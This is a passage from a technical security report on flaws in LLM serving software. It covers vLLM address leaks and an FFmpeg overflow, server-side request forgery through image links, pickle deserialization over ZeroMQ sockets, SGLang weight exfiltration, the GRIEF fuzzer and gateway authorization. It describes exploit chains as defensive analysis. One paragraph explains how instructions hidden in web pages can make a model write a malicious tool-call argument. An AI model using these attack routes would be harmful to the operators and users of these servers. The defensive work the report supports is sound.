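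The leaked address was useful because address space layout randomization (ASLR) places a program's code and data at random locations each time it starts. An attacker who can overwrite memory usually also needs the location of some useful code, and a wrong guess tends to crash the program. According to NVD, the leak cut the number of guesses from 4 billion to about 8. At one restart a minute, 4 billion guesses would take about 8,000 years. An operator could mistake eight crashes for ordinary server instability.

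The second flaw was in software that vLLM uses to decode video. vLLM relies on OpenCV, an image-processing library that includes its own copy of the video library FFmpeg. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains the error in FFmpeg's decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that can also supply the frames of a video. The decoder stores brightness and color in separate areas of memory, and the color areas can be smaller. A field in the file can change which area each type of data goes to, and the decoder applied the change without comparing sizes. A malicious file could therefore send the brightness data to a smaller color area, where the excess overwrote neighboring memory. If that memory held the address of a function that the program would call later, the attacker could replace it with the address of a function that runs system commands. The leaked address helped the attacker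 find that function.

The flaw affected versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1, and only on servers with a video model. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) gives it a score of 9.8 and notes that a default vLLM installation requires no login. Setting an API key did not prevent the attack, because the attacker could use an endpoint that the key does not protect. OX Security's headline figure of millions of servers is doubtful. Its article cites more than 3 million vLLM downloads a month, but one server can account for many downloads, and many servers have no video model.

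The decoder flaw had probably been public for almost five months. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), published on September 9, 2025, describes an overflow in the same decoder, caused by the same field. vLLM's advisory does not mention that CVE number, but the two descriptions match closely. Updating the operating system's copy of FFmpeg would not have changed the copy inside OpenCV, and some systems had no update to install. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) shows that by October 2025 Ubuntu had declined to fix FFmpeg in three long-term releases because the change was "too intrusive".

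### A leaked name in Triton

Wiz had found a similar chain in Triton in 2025. Triton's Python backend, which runs models written in Python, has a C++ part and a separate process that executes the model's code. The two exchange data through a shared memory region whose name includes a long random identifier. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* reports that a very large request could trigger an error message containing the full name.

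Triton also has a public feature that lets clients put their inputs in a shared memory region and give the server the region's name, which avoids copying large arrays over the network. Triton did not check whether the region belonged to the client, so an attacker who had learned the private region's name could register that region through this feature, then read and change its contents with ordinary inference requests. The private region held the backend's internal messages and pointers to other parts of memory. Wiz describes two ways an attacker could use control of these to execute code, but withholds the details.

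The vLLM attacker needed a decoder bug to overwrite memory, whereas the Triton attacker could use a documented feature. In both cases, a defense depended on the attacker not knowing a value that error messages included as ordinary debugging information.

TechRadar's *Security flaws in key Nvidia enterprise tool could have let hackers run* reports scores of 8.1 (CVE-2025-23319), 7.5 (CVE-2025-23320) and 5.9 (CVE-2025-23334) for the three Triton flaws. Together, the flaws could give an attacker without credentials control of the server, but an operator who rushed to patch only flaws scoring 9.0 or higher would have postponed all three. NVIDIA released the fixes on August 4, 2025, and operators need version 25.07 of both Triton and the Python backend. Some of Triton's other backends use the Python backend internally, so a server could be vulnerable even if its operator had never written a Python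 model.

### Safer errors and isolated decoders

vLLM's first repair removed memory addresses from error messages at four points in the code for its OpenAI-compatible API. This left gaps. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) describes other response paths, among them vLLM's imitation of Anthropic's API, that still returned the unedited message. GitLab lists no fix, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-54236* gives 0.23.1rc0 as the fixed version. The address alone does little harm, and vLLM had already updated OpenCV. Still, the leak would have made the next memory flaw in a decoder easier to exploit.

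A more reliable fix is to stop sending internal error text to callers. The server can instead return one of a few fixed messages, such as "unsupported image format", with a random reference number. It writes the full error to a private log under the same number, so developers can still investigate. Every endpoint has to do this, including those that catch their own errors, and an automated test can check this by sending each one a broken image.

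Generic error messages would have made both attacks harder, but the decoder would still have been faulty. Operators can limit the damage from such decoders by running them in a separate process with few privileges. The process receives the compressed file, returns an array of pixels and has no access to the network, secrets or GPU. The API server must check the array's size before using it. An attacker who takes over the decoder could still falsify pictures, and could see other users' files if the process handles them, but would need another flaw to reach the model or the provider keys. Isolating the decoder adds copying and some delay, which matters more for long videos than for single pictures.

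Running components in separate processes improves security only if the connection between them is tightly restricted. Triton ran Python models in their own process, but the shared memory connecting that process to the rest of the server was open to anyone who knew the memory's name.

### Media links as a way into the private network

An image link can cause harm even if every decoder works correctly, because a caller can use it for server-side request forgery, making the server send requests to internal services. The response is rarely an image, but the caller can still work out which internal services exist, because an error message may quote part of the response and a quick refusal looks different from a long wait.

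LMDeploy, a runtime from Shanghai AI Laboratory, fetched any web address in an image field without checking whether it was internal (CVE-2026-33626). The security company Sysdig put a vulnerable copy online as a honeypot, a decoy that records attacks. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first attempt came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database. The advisory had been on the project's own page since April 18, about three and a half days before the attempt, so the attacker may have had longer to prepare.

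The attacker made ten requests in eight minutes, the first for cloud credentials from the metadata service. In others, the attacker checked for a Redis data store, a MySQL database and other services on the same machine, and in one tried to make the server contact an outside address, which would have confirmed that the forgery worked. The attacker also tried an unprotected LMDeploy endpoint that can disconnect workers from each other in disaggregated serving. The cloud credentials could have been the most serious loss, because GPU machines often have access to stored models and training data.

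vLLM's developers have had to repair its media downloads repeatedly. CIRCL (2025) lists CVE-2025-6242 as fixed in 0.11.0, the release that added a list of allowed domains. Because the list is optional, a vulnerability scanner can report a server as fixed even though it still accepts links to any domain.

The list could still be bypassed. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24779* (2026) explains that vLLM used two libraries to read web addresses and that they interpreted backslashes differently. An attacker could write an address that one library read as an allowed domain and the other as an internal machine. Averlon's *CVE-2026-25960* describes the same kind of mismatch, which remained in the asynchronous download function after the fix. Vulners' entry on CVE-2026-34753 concerns the batch runner, a tool that processes a file of requests. In August 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026) reported that a model-specific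 processor had its own download code, which ignored the list and could also read files on the server.

| Record | Why a forged request was possible | Fixed in vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-6242 | No limit on destinations | 0.11.0, if the operator sets a list |
| CVE-2026-24779 | Two libraries read the address differently | 0.14.1 |
| CVE-2026-25960 | The asynchronous function still had such a mismatch | 0.17.0 |
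| CVE-2026-34753 | The batch runner fetched arbitrary addresses | 0.19.0 |
| CVE-2026-73560 | One model's processor used its own download code | 0.26.0 |

Averlon places the second repair in 0.15.1 instead of 0.14.1, a difference that no longer matters to anyone running 0.17.0 or later.

A sound check must examine the address that the server will contact. The server should parse the link once, look up the domain's IP address, reject private and local addresses, and connect to the same IP address it checked. If it looks up the domain again when connecting, an attacker who controls the domain can return a different address. A permitted site can also redirect the server to an internal address, so the server must repeat the check after every redirect or refuse all redirects. vLLM has a setting that refuses redirects, and its guide recommends considering it.

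A list of allowed domains protects the network, but even a perfect list doesn't ensure that the files on those domains are safe. The example list in vLLM's guide includes GitHub, where anyone can upload a malicious video, so the decoder still needs its own isolation.

As well as securing the runtime's code, operators should use network rules to block outgoing connections from the inference server, except to a few necessary services. These rules also cover download code that the developers forgot to protect. On Amazon's cloud, Sysdig recommends requiring the second version of the metadata service. That version makes a client first obtain a token, using a type of web request that a simple image download cannot make. This protects the cloud credentials but not a Redis store or another internal service, so the network rules are still necessary. If an application can fetch pictures safely itself,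 it can send their bytes in the request, and the runtime then needs no access to outside websites.

### What SGLang exposed to its callers

In July 2026, the CERT Coordination Center, a US organization that helps researchers and software makers disclose flaws, published a note on six vulnerabilities in SGLang (VU#281278). According to the note, SGLang did not sanitize the links in its image field, so a caller could make requests to internal services and read local files (CVE-2026-15974). An address that begins with `file://` refers to the server's own disk. Wiz's *CVE-2026-15974* recommends blocking these addresses as well as private networks.

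INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15974* (2026) lists versions up to 0.5.15 as affected and gives a score of 6.5 (medium). That score may be too low for many deployments, because a single file can contain a provider key or a cloud credential, and the damage then depends on what that key or credential gives access to.

Two other flaws in the note exposed credentials and the model. If the operator had set only an administrator key, SGLang's server-information endpoint publicly returned API keys and information about the file holding the server's encryption key (CVE-2026-15977). If the operator had set no API keys at all, a caller could use two endpoints to set up a broadcast of the model's weights between machines and then start the transfer (CVE-2026-15978). Runtimes have these functions because training systems need to exchange weights with them. Through this second flaw, an attacker could copy a company's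 entire private model without running any code on the server.

Another SGLang endpoint accepted LoRA adapter tensors in a request and read them in pickle format. It blocked dangerous functions by name, but the list was incomplete, so a caller could run commands (CVE-2026-15969). Blocklists used to scan model files have the same weakness, but an attacker using this endpoint does not have to wait for an operator to load a file.

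An earlier CERT/CC note, VU#777338, *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), describes how SGLang used the name of an uploaded file when deciding where to save it. A name containing `../`, which means "go up one folder", could place the file outside the upload folder, anywhere the server process could write (CVE-2026-7302). The remedy is to ignore the filename supplied by the client and generate a new one.

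Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* also covers SGLang's custom logit processors, functions that adjust the model's scores for possible next tokens. With this feature on, callers could send a function in the format of dill, an extension of pickle, and SGLang would load it without checking it (CVE-2026-7304). The feature is off by default, but according to the note, SGLang's documentation recommends it for serving the DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4 models, so operators who follow that advice lose the protection of the default.

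CERT/CC and Antiproof, which found the flaw, disagree about which servers are exposed. CERT/CC lists SGLang's multimodal generation mode as a condition for all three vulnerabilities in the note. For this one, Antiproof lists only the logit processor option and a reachable generation endpoint, and it places the code in SGLang's general serving runtime. Antiproof's account is the safer one for operators of text-only models to follow, because relying on CERT/CC's could leave their servers open if it is wrong.

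SGLang had no patches for either group of flaws when CERT/CC published its notes, and its maintainers had not responded to CERT/CC's attempts to coordinate. CERT/CC advised operators to keep untrusted networks away from the service and, in the July note, to disable endpoints they don't use. vLLM has moved further toward restrictive defaults and now rejects requests that try to change how it processes media, unless the operator has declared the callers trusted. An earlier edition of vLLM's guide did not mention this restriction. Features that load code, accept adapters or transfer weights belong on a separate administrative port, because ordinary chat users never need them.

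### Parsing what the model writes

After the model generates an answer, the runtime may have to parse it. Many applications let a model request a tool call, such as a search of an order database. The model writes the tool's name and arguments as text, in a format that varies between model families. The runtime finds this text and converts it into JSON for the application.

The model's output deserves as little trust as the request, because a caller can ask the model to write a particular string. A third party may also get the model to do this by hiding instructions in a web page or document that it reads.

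vLLM's parser for Qwen3-Coder, a family of programming models, had a serious flaw of this kind. When it met an argument of an unknown type, it passed the text to Python's `eval` function, which treats text as code and runs it. A caller who got the model to write Python code as a tool argument could therefore execute it on the server (CVE-2025-9141). The operator had to have turned on tool calling and selected this parser. Version 0.10.1.1 fixed the flaw. Python also has a function that reads only plain values such as numbers, strings and lists, which is all that a parser needs here.

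Another vLLM parser used a regular expression that could take an extremely long time on certain text, so a caller could stall the server by getting the model to output such text (CVE-2025-48887, fixed in 0.9.0). A grammar that forces the model to produce valid JSON does not solve such problems, because a valid JSON string can still contain harmful text.

Some deployments deliberately run code that the model writes. vLLM's optional demonstration tools include a code interpreter that runs Python in a Docker container, which separates the program from the rest of the machine. By default, the container has network access and may be able to reach internal services, including the unprotected ports that workers use. Operators who need this feature should block the container's network access or limit it to specific destinations.

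### Fuzzing with valid requests

Most of the flaws above depend on an unusual or malformed input. A serving runtime can also fail when every request is valid, because requests share a scheduler, a GPU and a cache. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2026) describes GRIEF, a fuzzer built to find such failures.

Whereas an ordinary fuzzer changes the bytes of one input, GRIEF changes a timed sequence of requests. Each sequence specifies when clients send requests, wait, cancel or disconnect, and how long their prompts are. The prompts are synthetic, and GRIEF can give them identical or different beginnings to control when requests should share cached results. It can also repeat a prompt under different conditions, which makes a changed answer easier to attribute to the server.

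GRIEF alters these sequences by shifting the timing, by adding, removing or changing events, and by joining parts of different sequences. It measures response times, memory use and KV cache activity to choose what to try next. For example, it may combine a sequence that fills the cache with another that puts a heavy load on the scheduler.

Recognizing a failure is harder than causing one. A crash is obvious, but a language model can give different answers to the same prompt without any fault in the server. GRIEF first looks for visible signs such as timeouts, very slow first tokens, corrupted text or cache memory that the server fails to release. It then replays the suspicious sequence with random choice of tokens turned off. If the replayed answer differs from the original, GRIEF finds the first token that changed and calculates

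Δ = log P(replayed token) − log P(original token),

with both probabilities taken from the replay. It dismisses the difference as harmless if the original token is still among the most likely candidates and Δ is below a chosen limit. Suppose the two tokens have probabilities of 41% and 40%. Using natural logarithms, Δ is about 0.02, and a tiny rounding difference could have changed the choice. With probabilities of 90% and 1%, Δ is 4.5, which suggests that something disturbed the original calculation.

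GRIEF can also track individual KV cache blocks and look for reuse that should be impossible, such as one adapter's results appearing in another adapter's request. It reports such an anomaly only if it recurs in at least two thirds of repeated runs.

The researchers tested vLLM 0.18.0 and 0.19.0 and SGLang 0.5.10.post1. Their initial tests ran for eight hours on each runtime with a small Qwen model of half a billion parameters. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers confirmed 10 and two received CVE numbers. Their breakdown by type accounts for only 13:

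| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Corrupted state or failed isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The most worrying failure changed other users' answers without producing an error. Zhao and colleagues examined one such KV cache bug, CVE-2026-7141, by giving school mathematics problems to a larger model, Qwen3-8B. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times beside a normal request and ten times beside a request that triggered the bug. In one case, the model answered 87 when the problem ran alone but 63 in all ten runs with the triggering request, because it left 24 out of the final sum. The wrong answer was still fluent and correctly formatted.

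The study describes some wrong values as copied from another request, but its follow-up test gives little support for that. When the researchers replaced the attacker's prompt with unrelated text, the victim's corrupted answer did not change. The bug let an attacker corrupt the victim's answer, but the experiment did not show that the attacker could choose its content or read the victim's prompt.

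In another test, a single client slowed a vLLM server for everyone by repeating one type of valid request for 47 minutes, never running more than one at a time. During the attack, only 16 of the other users' requests received any answer, and their median wait for the first token was 18.8 seconds, up from 12.1 milliseconds before the attack. The server reported no error and recovered once the attack ended. The researchers traced the delay to the operating system repeatedly pausing the engine core while the GPU was idle. Reordering vLLM's request queue would not fix this, because the scheduler cannot run during those pauses.

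GRIEF also found a crash in SGLang within about two minutes. A sequence of 53 events triggered it by mixing requests for the base model with requests for two LoRA adapters while the KV cache was under pressure. SGLang accepted each kind of request on its own, but the combination left the scheduler with an incorrect record of which adapters were loaded, and the server stopped. Replaying the sequence crashed a new server in about ten seconds.

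These results are strong evidence that testing requests one at a time misses serious bugs. They give little indication of how common such bugs are, because the study covered only two runtimes and did not measure how many known faults GRIEF would miss. The study also did not test attacks on production services, where rate limits and separate servers for each customer could reduce the effects. Other runtimes, and deployments spread over several machines, may need additional test code.

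In avoiding false alarms, GRIEF can dismiss real corruption that changes the model's probabilities only slightly. It would also miss a fault that produces the same wrong answer in the original run and the replay. Because it sends only valid requests, it would not have found the Pillow leak, the JPEG 2000 overflow or the forged media links. Zhao and colleagues leave tool calling and structured output to future work, so those parsers still need fuzzers that send malformed schemas and hostile model output.

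## Messages between serving processes

In the reference deployment, all of vLLM's processes run on one machine, so their messages can stay there. A model too large for one machine needs workers on several, and their messages cross a network. Many runtimes accepted these messages from any machine that could connect and decoded them with pickle, which can run code while decoding. An attacker who could reach the right port could run code on a GPU server without an API key or a prompt.

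### What the workers exchange

A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. The 405-billion-parameter model in vLLM's example has about 810 gigabytes of weights and also needs memory for the KV cache, so it needs at least two such servers.

Runtimes divide a model among workers in several ways, which they often combine. With tensor parallelism, each worker holds a slice of every layer, and the workers merge their partial results as they go through the layers. With pipeline parallelism, each worker holds a run of consecutive layers and passes its output to the worker that holds the next ones. Some models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Expert parallelism puts the experts on different workers, so a token's data must be sent to the workers that hold its experts. Disaggregated serving also transfers KV cache blocks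 from prefill workers to decode workers.

Most of this traffic consists of tensors and cache blocks. Scheduling commands, which might list the next requests to process or tell a prefill worker that it can free a cache block, are far smaller. PyNcclPipe, an older vLLM component for moving KV cache between machines, used separate channels for cache blocks and control messages. According to OSV, the cache blocks travelled between GPUs and the control messages between CPUs, as Python objects. The remote code execution flaw was in the control messages.

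The receiver of a tensor needs to know little more than its shape and number type, whereas a command is an object with many fields, which change whenever developers add a feature. Pickle converts almost any Python object to bytes without a predefined message format. Orca Security calls it "the path of least resistance" for projects focused mainly on model performance.

### From an open socket to running code

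With ZeroMQ, one program listens at an address and another connects to it. ZeroMQ accepts any connection unless the developers turn on authentication. Its Python library, pyzmq, has a function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and unpickles it in one step.

A pickled message, like a pickled weight file, can run code while the receiver decodes it, so an attacker only has to connect and send one message.

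Some programs check whether the message has the expected type after decoding it. This is too late, because pickle builds the object by following the sender's instructions, so an attacker's function has already run by the time the program checks the type. The program may then log an error and discard the message, which makes the attack look like a harmless fault. A useful check has to examine the raw bytes before decoding.

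An attack is harder if the vulnerable program makes the connection instead of listening for one. In vLLM's older engine, the secondary machines connected to the primary one and unpickled what it sent, so an outsider could not simply connect to a secondary machine. OSV describes the flaw mainly as a way for an attacker who had taken over the primary machine to take over the rest. An attacker on the same local network could also redirect the secondary machines' traffic to a false primary.

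### ShadowMQ

The security company Oligo found this combination of ZeroMQ and pickle in multiple projects and named it ShadowMQ. Oligo first found it in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on language models (Lumelsky, 2025, *ShadowMQ*). Llama Stack called `recv_pyobj` on sockets that required no login. Meta replaced pickle with a JSON-based format in October 2024 (CVE-2024-50050).

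Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve. Modular replaced pickle with MessagePack, a compact format for plain data (CVE-2025-60455). NVIDIA kept pickle but made TensorRT-LLM check a cryptographic code on each message (CVE-2025-23254). When Lumelsky published the study in November 2025, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable.

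Lumelsky counts vLLM as fixed because a new engine had replaced the vulnerable one as the default. But the maintainers had declined to repair the old engine, so operators who switched it back on were still exposed. OSV lists 0.10.0 as the first unaffected version.

Copying explains part of the spread. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both projects. The Hacker News' *researchers find serious ai bugs* (2025) is more cautious than Oligo's headline and attributes "at least a few cases" to direct copying. Oligo first noticed the flaw in Llama Stack, but the code did not necessarily originate there, and Lumelsky does not show that any project copied it from Llama Stack. Some developers may have independently chosen the same convenient function. The Hacker News adds that pyzmq also addressed the issue, but `recv_pyobj` evidently still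 unpickled messages, because LMDeploy still had a flaw in 2026 that depended on this behavior.

Oligo also searched the internet for ZeroMQ's distinctive opening bytes and found thousands of exposed sockets, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. This count is a poor estimate of how many servers an attacker could have taken over, because many programs unrelated to AI use ZeroMQ and the opening bytes don't show whether the program behind a socket uses pickle.

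### The same flaw in 2026

Researchers kept finding such flaws after Oligo's study, mostly in features for spreading work across machines.

| Component and record | Feature involved | Who can reach it | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang broker, CVE-2026-3059 | Multimodal generation | Any machine that can connect to the port | 0.5.10 |
| SGLang encoder receiver, CVE-2026-3060 | Encoder disaggregation over ZeroMQ | Any machine that can connect to the port | 0.5.10 |
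| SGLang expert backup, CVE-2026-14890 | Expert-parallel backup | Any machine that can connect to the port | None as of July 16, 2026 |
| LightLLM master node, CVE-2026-26220 | Prefill-decode disaggregation | Any machine that can reach the master node | 1.2.0 |
| KTransformers scheduler, CVE-2026-26210 | `balance_serve` mode | Any machine that can connect to the port | 0.5.4, probably incomplete |
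| KTransformers scheduler, CVE-2026-63767 | Scheduler server | Any machine that can connect to the port | Commit def0f93, after 0.6.3 |
| LMDeploy engine, CVE-2026-76850 | Disaggregated serving | Anyone who can call the web API, unless the operator set a key | 0.16.0 |
| LMCache server, CVE-2026-105192 | Multiprocess mode | Only the same machine by default; other machines if the operator sets a routable address | 0.5.6 |

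SGLang's multimodal server starts its message broker automatically, on the port number after the web server's, so an operator may not know the broker exists. Orca Security, which found CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, counted more than 20 places in SGLang's code that unpickle data. Ordinary text-only servers don't open either of the two sockets.

SGLang's maintainers did not respond to Orca or CERT/CC before publication in March 2026, so Orca's article lists no fix. CERT/CC later revised its note (VU#665416) to say that version 0.5.10 fixes the flaws. The note also covers a debugging script that unpickles crash records from disk (CVE-2026-3989). To exploit this flaw, an attacker has to plant a file and wait for an operator to replay it.

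In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another listening socket (VU#326070). The maintainers had begun moving SGLang to MessagePack by then, but the setting that allows pickle between processes was still on by default. CERT/CC recommends turning that setting off. Operators who installed 0.5.10 in the spring could still be vulnerable if they used the backup feature.

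LightLLM, another open-source runtime, received pickled messages over WebSockets, a protocol for lasting connections to a web server. NVD's *CVE-2026-26220* lists versions up to 1.1.0 as affected, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-8395* (2026) lists 1.2.0 as the fixed version. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026), every version through 1.2.0 has a similar flaw in its configuration server, which unpickles the first message on one of its WebSocket connections without requiring a login. A scan for unsafe ZeroMQ calls would have missed both flaws.

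A security fix for KTransformers, a runtime from the kvcache-ai project, appears to have been incomplete. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) describes a scheduler that listens on every network interface and unpickles messages, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-34754* (2026) lists 0.5.4 as the fixed version. Three months later, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) listed every version up to 0.6.3 as affected by what looks like the same fault in the same scheduler. Operators should therefore install a version that includes the later fix, commit def0f93.

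Evidence of attacks is scarce. Orca knew of none against SGLang's two sockets when it published its findings. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation of the KTransformers flaw on July 21 but judged that attackers could automate such attacks.

### How a web request chose LMDeploy's peer

Disaggregated serving needs a way to introduce workers to each other. In LMDeploy, a web request told an engine which other engine to connect to. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* shows how an attacker could use this:

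1. The attacker sends a request that asks the engine to connect to a new peer, and gives the address of a machine that the attacker controls.
2. The engine connects its receiving socket to that address.
3. The attacker's machine sends a pickled message.
4. The engine unpickles the message, which runs the attacker's code, and only then checks whether it is a request to free cache memory.

The web endpoints required a key only if the operator had set one. The flaw affected versions from 0.9.2 until the fix in 0.16.0, but only when disaggregated serving was in use, because the engine does not listen for these messages otherwise.

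Blocking incoming connections to the engine's internal ports would not have stopped this attack, because the engine itself connected to the attacker. The first public report missed this. According to *CVE-2026-76850*, a guide for operators, the reporter identified the unsafe unpickling on July 29, 2026, and a later review pointed out that it could be reached through the web request, not a listening port. An operator who followed the original description might have closed the wrong port.

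LMDeploy's developers released a fix on August 19. The engine now reads the messages as JSON and checks them against a fixed schema before use. It logs and skips messages that don't fit, so an attacker cannot stop the receiving loop by sending a bad one. The guide recommends an API key as a stopgap for operators who cannot upgrade. A key keeps anonymous callers out, but ordinary users who have it could presumably still send the request.

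The guide describes a fix that changes how the engine reads a message, but mentions no limit on which peers a caller can choose. If there is none, a caller could still make the engine connect to an address inside the private network, much like the image links in the previous section, or to a false peer that sends well-formed requests to free cache memory. Operators should keep these endpoints away from users even after upgrading. The attacker in Sysdig's LMDeploy honeypot had tried a related endpoint in April, so at least one attacker already knew that LMDeploy exposed controls for its workers.

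A safer design would take the list of peers from the operator's configuration or an authenticated controller and reject any other address.

### llama.cpp's memory errors

llama.cpp can also split a model across machines. Each helper machine runs a remote procedure call (RPC) server, which stores tensors and performs calculations for the main program. The server is written in C++ and does not use pickle, yet attackers could run code on it too.

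ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes one such flaw in builds from b11450 until the fix in b12658. A client can ask the server to copy one tensor onto another. If the destination tensor had no elements, the server skipped the check that the destination lay inside the memory set aside for it. The client could then make the server write elsewhere in its memory, which could crash the server or let the attacker run code.

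The protocol made this easier because clients can request the memory addresses of the server's buffers. ASLR, which hides a program's memory layout from attackers, gives little protection when the server discloses those addresses. Identifying each buffer by an arbitrary number instead of its address would prevent this disclosure, but the missing check would still be a bug.

Other flaws in the same component also come from checks that the server skipped or never had:

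- NVD's *CVE-2026-34159* concerns tensors whose buffer field is zero. The server did not check their bounds at all until build b8492.
- Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-39909* (2026) describes stored calculations that still referred to memory the server had freed. An attacker could fill that memory with new content and run the calculation again. Build b8585 fixed this.
- Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) concerns fields that describe a tensor's operation. The fix for CVE-2026-34159 had added a single check and left these fields unvalidated. GitHub closed the issue automatically after a period of inactivity.

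Replacing pickle does not prevent bugs like these. A schema can require a tensor's size to be a whole number, but the server also has to check that the size fits the memory it is about to use. Memory errors usually take more skill to exploit than an open pickle socket, which an attacker can exploit with one message.

*Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) cites an analysis that counts CVE-2026-137567 as the component's third critical flaw in about five weeks. No attacks were known by late November. The flaw does not affect people who run llama.cpp on one machine and have never started the RPC server. The project's documentation calls the RPC feature "fragile and insecure" and warns against running it on an open network.

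### Is a private network enough?

vLLM's maintainers take a similar position. Because the traffic between machines is insecure by default, vLLM's guide tells operators to put all machines in a deployment on an isolated network. Its firewall advice is to block every incoming connection except those to the API server's port, and to let only trusted machines reach the internal ports.

This is reasonable advice for a few machines on their own network, but developers sometimes make it hard to follow.

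Some ports were exposed because address settings did not work as operators expected. PyNcclPipe's private-address setting failed because PyTorch used the address only for outgoing connections. PyTorch's developers told vLLM that this was intentional, and vLLM added a workaround in 0.8.5. SGLang's multimodal server also had a setting for the broker's address, but the code ignored it. An operator who carefully followed either program's documentation would still have exposed the port.

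Other features need an address that other machines can reach. In disaggregated mode, LightLLM cannot be set to listen only on the local machine, according to CVE Reports' *CVE-2026-26220* (2026). Mooncake, a system for sharing KV cache between machines, is useful only if the machines can connect. OSV's *CVE-2025-29783* (2025) reports that vLLM's Mooncake integration unpickled messages and listened on every interface. vLLM 0.8.0 fixed that flaw, but about six weeks later GitLab's *CVE-2025-32444* (2025) described a similar one in the same integration. Listening on one private interface would have been enough for sharing the cache.

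LMCache stores KV cache outside the runtime so that several vLLM workers can reuse it. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports research by the software company JFrog, which disclosed CVE-2026-105192 on October 7. LMCache's server listened only on the local machine by default, but the project's Kubernetes example overrode this default and made it listen on every interface. The official container images also ran the server as root, the account with full privileges. A team that copied the example and used the official image would have let any machine that could connect to the server take full control of the container.

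A private network may also contain many more machines than the deployment needs. By default, Kubernetes lets the containers of unrelated applications connect to one another, so an attacker who takes over a forgotten test application inside the cluster could reach the workers' ports. The maintainers are right that these channels don't belong on the internet, but the channels must also be closed to machines outside the deployment. Developers who ship a feature that needs a routable address should include authentication.

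### What each repair leaves open

Replacing pickle with a typed format removes the easiest route to code execution. JSON can carry only plain data, and a schema defines which fields the receiver should accept. MessagePack needs more care because it lets programs define their own extension types. When JFrog found the flaw in LMCache, the software already used MessagePack but unpickled one extension type. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), version 0.5.6 removed pickle and accepts only a fixed list of types. Its developers also made the containers run without root privileges and changed the examples to listen locally.

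Upgrades make such changes difficult because old and new processes may have to work together for a while. CERT/CC's proposed patch for SGLang tried MessagePack first and fell back to pickle if that failed. As Orca points out, an attacker could send a message that MessagePack can't decode, so the fallback is acceptable only if no other machine can connect. LMCache changed its message format outright, which is safer, but operators should plan to upgrade the cache server and its workers together.

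A typed format doesn't show who sent a message, so anyone who can connect could still send valid commands or overload the receiver. OffSeq's November 2026 entry on LMDeploy describes an endpoint in the runtime's disaggregated-serving proxy that lets callers exhaust its memory without logging in. The affected versions include 0.16.0, the release that removed pickle from the engine's messages. Harmful values can also arrive in ordinary user requests. Before vLLM 0.30.0, one malformed cache setting in a request could crash an engine that used LMCache's multiprocess mode (CVE-2026-105756).

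TensorRT-LLM authenticates messages with a hash-based message authentication code (HMAC), which the sender calculates from the message and a shared secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and must reject any message with a wrong code before unpickling it. An eavesdropper can still read the messages and, unless they carry a counter or timestamp, can record one and send it again. Because TensorRT-LLM kept pickle, an attacker who takes over one worker and finds the key could run code on every other worker that accepts that key.

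ZeroMQ also has a built-in protocol, CURVE, that encrypts connections and lets each side verify the other's key. The operator must then distribute keys to new workers, including those an autoscaler adds. Encryption would not have been enough in LMDeploy's case, because the engine would have authenticated itself to whichever machine the attacker named. The engine also needs a way to identify trusted peers.

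Listening only on the local machine blocks direct connections from other machines and takes little effort. It suits the reference deployment, whose workers all share one server. Other programs on that server can still connect, and the method doesn't work for workers on different machines.

Those workers need network rules that allow connections only from members of the same deployment. In Kubernetes, the operator can write these rules as a network policy, but they have no effect unless the cluster's networking software enforces them. The rules should also restrict outgoing connections, which would have stopped LMDeploy's engine from reaching an attacker on the internet. JFrog notes that a firewall reduces the risk from LMCache's flaw but doesn't remove it, because any machine still allowed to connect can run code. A malicious model on one worker could therefore take over the others, since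 the rules let them connect to each other.

The usual objection to authentication and encryption, that they slow down every answer, applies mainly to tensors and KV cache blocks, which workers exchange constantly and in large amounts. Control messages are small, and checking them should take little time compared with the model's calculations. A runtime could authenticate its commands and send the tensors unencrypted over an isolated network, as long as it checks their sizes. An attacker on that network could still read the tensors, or alter the model's answers by changing them.

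## How a gateway decides who may do what

Operators can hide worker sockets behind network rules, but a gateway has to accept connections from its users. Its security therefore depends on correctly deciding what the sender of each request may do. Researchers have found flaws in LiteLLM at every stage of that decision. Most were familiar web-application mistakes, such as a missing permission check.

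### From virtual key to provider

In the reference deployment, the support application sends its virtual key with each chat request. LiteLLM handles the request in this order:

1. It reads the key from the request's `Authorization` header.
2. It looks up the key in its cache or database and finds the key's owner.
3. It finds the owner's role.
4. It checks whether the caller may use the requested route, the part of a web address that selects an endpoint.
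5. The endpoint's own code, called a handler, checks which records the caller may touch and which fields the caller may change.
6. LiteLLM picks the provider key for the requested model.
7. It forwards the request to the provider with that key.

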